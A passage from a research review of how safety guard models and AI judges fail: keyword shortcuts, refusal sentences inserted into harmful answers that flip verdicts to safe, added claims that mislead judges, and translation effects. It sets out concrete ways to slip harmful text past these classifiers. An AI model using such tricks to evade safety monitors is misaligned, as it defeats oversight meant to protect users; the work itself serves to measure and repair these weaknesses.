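Using the mean of the paraphrases' scores as the target pushed scores towards the safe end, and accuracy on the BeaverTails dataset fell by about 1%. The paper's alternative converts the scores to log odds and looks for outliers. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile. If a few score much less safe, it is the 75th, and otherwise it is the 40th. For scores of 0.2, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.9, where higher means safer, the mean is 0.41 but the alternative target is about 0.24, because the single high score has little influence on it.

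This training reduced the average of the three rates by 58% across the six guards. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose by one to three percentage points for five of them. This suggests that the training did more than make those guards more uniform, since that alone wouldn't have raised their accuracy.

The improvement was less consistent for unfamiliar styles, such as legal prose or pirate talk. For three of the six guards, changed verdicts became more common among answers they had confidently scored as safe. The rate rose from 18.9% to 26.9% for the larger Granite Guardian.

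Rates within score groups are also a poor way to compare a guard before and after a change, because the change can move answers from one group to another. Temperature scaling never changes the sign of the log odds, so it can't move a score across 0.5 or alter a verdict. Yet it reduced ShieldGemma's rate in the middle group from 50% to 3%, because it moved stable answers into that group. A rate over all answers would not have this problem.

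### Keywords that no longer fit the training data

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for specific words that might drive the verdicts of guard models on prompts. They ranked the words w in the guards' training data by local mutual information with each label y:

$$\text{LMI}(w, y) = p(w, y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

The first factor favours common words, and the second favours words that occur mostly under one label. Suppose half of all text is harmful and 80% of a word's occurrences are in harmful text. If the word makes up 1% of all words, its value is 0.008 × ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.004. A word with the same split that is a hundred times rarer gets a hundredth of that. In WildGuard's training data, question words and the question mark ranked near the top for safe prompts, because safe prompts were often questions and harmful ones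 were often commands.

Tasawong and colleagues then built prompts from 1 to 100 random words on the harmful list. They considered these prompts harmless, but WildGuard and NemoGuard rejected more of them as the number of words grew. Rejections did not rise this way with random words from the models' vocabulary. In a second test, they appended up to 100 words from the safe list to 683 harmful prompts. WildGuard missed about 20 of these and NemoGuard 135. Judging by their detection rates on the unedited prompts, the classifiers would have missed about 5 and 40 anyway, so the added words raised their miss rates by roughly 2 and 14 percentage points.

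Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, object that adding many keywords may change a prompt's meaning or add evidence that bears on the label. This is a good objection to the first test, because a hundred words taken from harmful prompts probably suggest a harmful topic to a human reader too, and random vocabulary doesn't control for that. It has less force against the second test, because question words reveal little about a topic and the prompt still contains the full harmful request.

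#### What happens on other test sets

If a guard depends on these words, it should do worse where they no longer go with the same labels. Tasawong and colleagues counted them in six test sets and compared the counts with WildGuard's results. The table shows the two most informative sets beside the training data:

| Prompts | Words from the safe list | Words from the harmful list |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, safe | 33.0% | 16.5% |
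| Training data, harmful | 9.6% | 34.4% |
| ORBench, safe | 14.6% | 29.8% |
| ORBench, harmful | 18.4% | 28.3% |
| XSTest, safe | 29.4% | 13.2% |
| XSTest, harmful | 36.2% | 13.5% |

Only 39.9% of the prompts that WildGuard flagged on ORBench were harmful, compared with 98.4% on XSTest. ORBench's safe prompts resemble the harmful training prompts, while XSTest's resemble the safe ones. Tasawong and colleagues take this gap in precision as a sign of reliance on keywords.

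The harmful XSTest prompts, however, contain even more words from the safe list than the safe prompts do, so a guard that relied on the two lists would let nearly all of them through. WildGuard caught 91.5% of them, so it must use something beyond the listed words. That could include rarer, more informative words, which this ranking tends to leave out.

Tasawong and colleagues also tried to remove the influence of the keywords without retraining. They shuffled the words of each prompt, ran WildGuard on the result and subtracted part of that output from the original one. At full strength, correcting for the harmful list raised average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% and lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for the safe list lowered precision and raised recall. Changing the threshold would also trade precision against recall, and the best F1 was only 1.2 points above the original, so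 the correction may have removed little that was specific to keywords.

### Refusals added to harmful answers

Feng and colleagues tested a single short sentence rather than heaps of words. They started from two training datasets that record both whether an answer is harmful and whether it refuses the request. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labelled "unharmful", whereas 78% of the other answers to harmful prompts are labelled harmful. In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. A guard trained on such data could learn to treat any answer containing a refusal as safe, whatever else the answer contains.

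To test this, Feng and colleagues inserted refusal sentences into harmful answers without altering any of the original text. They tried three sentences at the start of each of 282 harmful answers, along with three control sentences that didn't refuse anything, one of them an unrelated fact. The table shows the share of harmful answers for which at least one of the three sentences changed the guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful:

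| Guard model | Refusal sentences | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner, 1B | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner, 8B | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 8.87% | 4.96% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 6.03% | 3.90% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2, 8B | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, 4B | 4.93% | 3.55% |

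WildGuard's 37.72% understates the effect because it is a share of all harmful answers, and WildGuard classified only 67.38% of them as harmful before the edit. The refusals changed more than half of those classifications.

The first three guards were trained on the two datasets that Feng and colleagues examined, and the two Nemotron guards on Aegis 2.0 or data derived from it. Aegis 2.0 includes an extra 5,200 safe answers that, besides refusing, explain the harm, offer an alternative or steer the conversation elsewhere. A guard trained on these examples can't rely on stock refusals to recognise most safe answers, so it has to learn other signs. The match between training data and vulnerability suggests that the data may matter, but the guards also differ in their underlying models and training methods. Training the same model separately on each kind of data would be a better test.

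For the larger versions of Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, refusals had an effect only about two points larger than unrelated sentences did. Some rates were much higher when the refusal came at the end of an answer, up to 59.39% for WildGuard on a second test set. But Feng and colleagues inserted the unrelated sentences only at the start, so it is unclear how much of this increase comes from adding any sentence at the end.

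#### A keyword or an idea

Feng and colleagues inserted progressively longer pieces of two of the refusals into answers for WildGuard to classify. The opening words of the first refusal changed 4.63% of verdicts, a longer fragment changed 9.96%, and the full sentence changed 21.35%. For the second refusal, the figures were 7.12%, 16.01% and 37.72%. The last part of the sentence, which doesn't express a refusal, had no effect when inserted alone. They conclude that WildGuard responds to how completely a text expresses a refusal, which an accumulation of keywords can't explain by itself.

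This is evidence for a partly semantic shortcut, but simple word weights could produce the same pattern. Suppose the opening words lower the log odds of "harmful" by 2 and the last part lowers them by 1, so the whole sentence lowers them by 3. The last part alone changes no verdicts if no answer is within 1 of the threshold, the opening changes a few if a few answers are between 1 and 2 above it, and the whole sentence changes many if many are between 2 and 3 above it. Comparing the log odds would show whether the effects are additive. Familiarity could also explain the pattern, since Feng and colleagues took the sentences from the most frequent refusals in WildGuard's training data, and an n-gram model could learn those as units.

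Results for other phrasings suggest that both meaning and wording matter. Six refusals with much the same meaning each changed more of WildGuard's verdicts than any control did, so the effect doesn't depend on one fixed string. But the share of verdicts changed ranged from 7.12% to 37.72%, and the six rates should have been closer together if WildGuard responded only to the meaning of a refusal.

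Five of the guards also separately classify whether an answer is a refusal. When an inserted sentence changed WildGuard's harm verdict, it also changed the refusal verdict 61.6% of the time. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the figure was only 18.6%. In many cases, then, the added sentence led the guard to classify an answer as harmless even though it still classified the answer as complying with the request.

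#### Switching off part of the guard

Feng and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut from seven guards without retraining them. They gave each attention head or neuron an on-off switch. Using about 300 cases in which a refusal had misled the guard, they ran an optimisation procedure that divided these components into a group that had to reproduce the guard's normal behaviour and a group that had to reproduce its mistakes. They then permanently switched off the second group, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components.

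The repair lowered the mean rate of changed verdicts from 16.39% to 3.44%, and WildGuard's rate from 37.72% to 2.85%. It used only refusals at the start of an answer, but it also worked for refusals in the middle or at the end, and on BeaverTails, which the repair had not used. The guards remained about as good at recognising real refusals, so a guard can apparently keep this ability without treating every refusal as proof of safety.

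Part of the improvement may come from the repaired guards labelling answers "harmful" more often in general. Average recall on unedited answers rose from 71.63% to 76.70%, while F1 stayed about the same. The reported figures for the smaller Llama Guard imply that its precision fell from about 70% to 56%. The 3.44% figure is also lower than the average of 4.2% that control sentences caused before the repair, which suggests that the repair did more than remove a reaction to refusals. Lowering the original guards' threshold until their recall matched that of the repaired guards would show how much a simple shift can achieve.

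### Other additions to an unchanged answer

Additions other than refusals can also mislead a classifier. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) placed nine kinds of fixed text before or after chatbot answers and compared eight judges. For most of the judges, they measured how often the verdict changed on identical input. They also separated additions that only change the tone from those that make a new claim, such as one about the answer's purpose.

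Additions that changed only the tone had little effect on most judges. They altered 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, and at most 0.6% for the other language models. Additions that made claims had more effect. One type of claim altered 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on harmful answers, compared with 0.5% for plain repetition, and another altered 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's. The guard model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b never changed more than 1.2% of its verdicts, which is within its own noise.

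A judge that works by keywords behaves quite differently. Zhou and colleagues tested one that searches for refusal phrases. Adding one sentence made it label as unsafe all 287 refusals it had previously judged correctly, while the other eight additions changed none of its verdicts. A classifier's verdicts can therefore stay stable under a handful of edits because the edits missed the words that affect it.

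Instructions matter as well as the model. The 19.9% fell to 1.7% when GPT-4o-mini received a scoring sheet with instructions to ignore tone and framing. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found much larger effects for three small language models used as judges. Between 57% and 100% of their correct verdicts on harmful answers changed in response to at least one of several additions, though the 100% comes from only 16 answers. The figure was 3.4% for a classifier built for the task.

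### Translation

Translation changes nearly every word, so a score that depends on English vocabulary should become useless. But a score can also get worse because the model processes the other language poorly, and the two causes are easy to confuse.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate such causes statistically. They studied chatbots' own refusals and not safety classifiers, so their results are only indirect evidence about harm scores. They put 315 prompts in ten languages to 61 configurations, many of which were the same model with different randomness settings, and collected ten answers each time. In their model, the probability that configuration j answers prompt i safely in language L is

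$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

In the first bracket, which describes the chatbot, θ is its general safety and δ is the difference the language makes to it. In the second, which describes the task, β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is any difficulty the prompt has only in this language. The factor α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer chatbots from less safe ones, and σ turns the result into a probability. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

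Suppose a chatbot has θ = 1 and a prompt has α = 1 and β = 0. In English, the chatbot answers the prompt safely 73% of the time. If δ is −0.5, γ is 0.3 and τ is 0.2 in Swahili, that rate falls to σ(0), or 50%. The raw rates show only the total drop. In the model, half of the drop comes from the chatbot (δ), three tenths from the language (γ) and the rest from the prompt (τ).

Poor translation explained only about 1% of the variance in τ, though it did account for some extreme cases. In one prompt, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Native speakers found that 12 of 30 well-translated prompts with extreme τ values referred to something foreign to the culture or sounded less threatening in the new language. Even a correct translation can therefore change how harmful a request seems.

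Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English. These included all 16 versions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. If Grok refused mainly because of English trigger words, it should have been safest in English. Grok might have seemed safer in Bengali because it didn't understand the requests, so Zhang and colleagues checked its answers for signs of incomprehension. They found these in only 2.2% of answers, and correcting for them changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point.

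#### Guard models when only the request changes language

In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) provide more direct evidence about guard models. They translated the user requests in AgentDojo-Traj into five languages and left everything else, including the agent's actions, in English. They also reworded the requests in English in six ways and made a placebo version with different spacing.

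Across nine small guards, translation into French changed verdicts 1.5 percentage points more often than the placebo did, and translation into Amharic changed them 4.4 points more often. Rewording in English changed verdicts at most 1.4 points more often than the placebo for any general-purpose guard. Translation had a larger effect than rewording on every guard that was affected by either.

The effect grew as the languages became rarer, which suggests that the guards were weak in those languages. But a guard that relied on English word forms would show a similar order, because French and German share many more words and word parts with English than Swahili or Amharic do, and Amharic has its own script. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest that the guards may instead have reacted to the mismatch between the two languages, since the changed verdicts tended to fall on actions where the agent's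 own reasoning repeated the request in English.

Stable verdicts in tests of this kind don't necessarily show that a guard understands the request. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most stable guard, gave the same verdicts in every language, but it also gave them when it didn't receive the request at all, so its stability on these actions doesn't show how well it understands Amharic.

#### Telling the causes apart

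*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a multilingual guard model, notes that a guard may understand a language well but still misclassify text in it, because its training never taught it where to draw the line between safe and harmful in that language.

A few more tests could distinguish these explanations. If a guard's underlying model can't translate the text back into English or answer simple questions about it, weak language ability is the likely cause. If it can, and the guard's AUROC in that language is as high as in English, the scores have only shifted and a new threshold will fix most of the problem. If the model passes those language tests but the guard ranks harmful and harmless text poorly, and English paraphrases with unusual vocabulary cause similar errors, reliance on specific words is the best explanation.

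A guard can do well in many languages and still rely on trigger words. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, its guard did better than earlier ones on answers in all ten major languages tested. A guard trained on many languages can learn trigger words in each of them. Even a guard whose safety training was entirely in English might react to translations of English trigger words, because multilingual models tend to represent words with the same meaning in similar ways. Such a guard would pass a translation test while still reacting to single words and ignoring the sentence around them. Testing it on translations of both halves of Wu and Wei's minimal pairs would expose the problem, because the harmful request and its harmless counterpart would still share most of their words in the new language.
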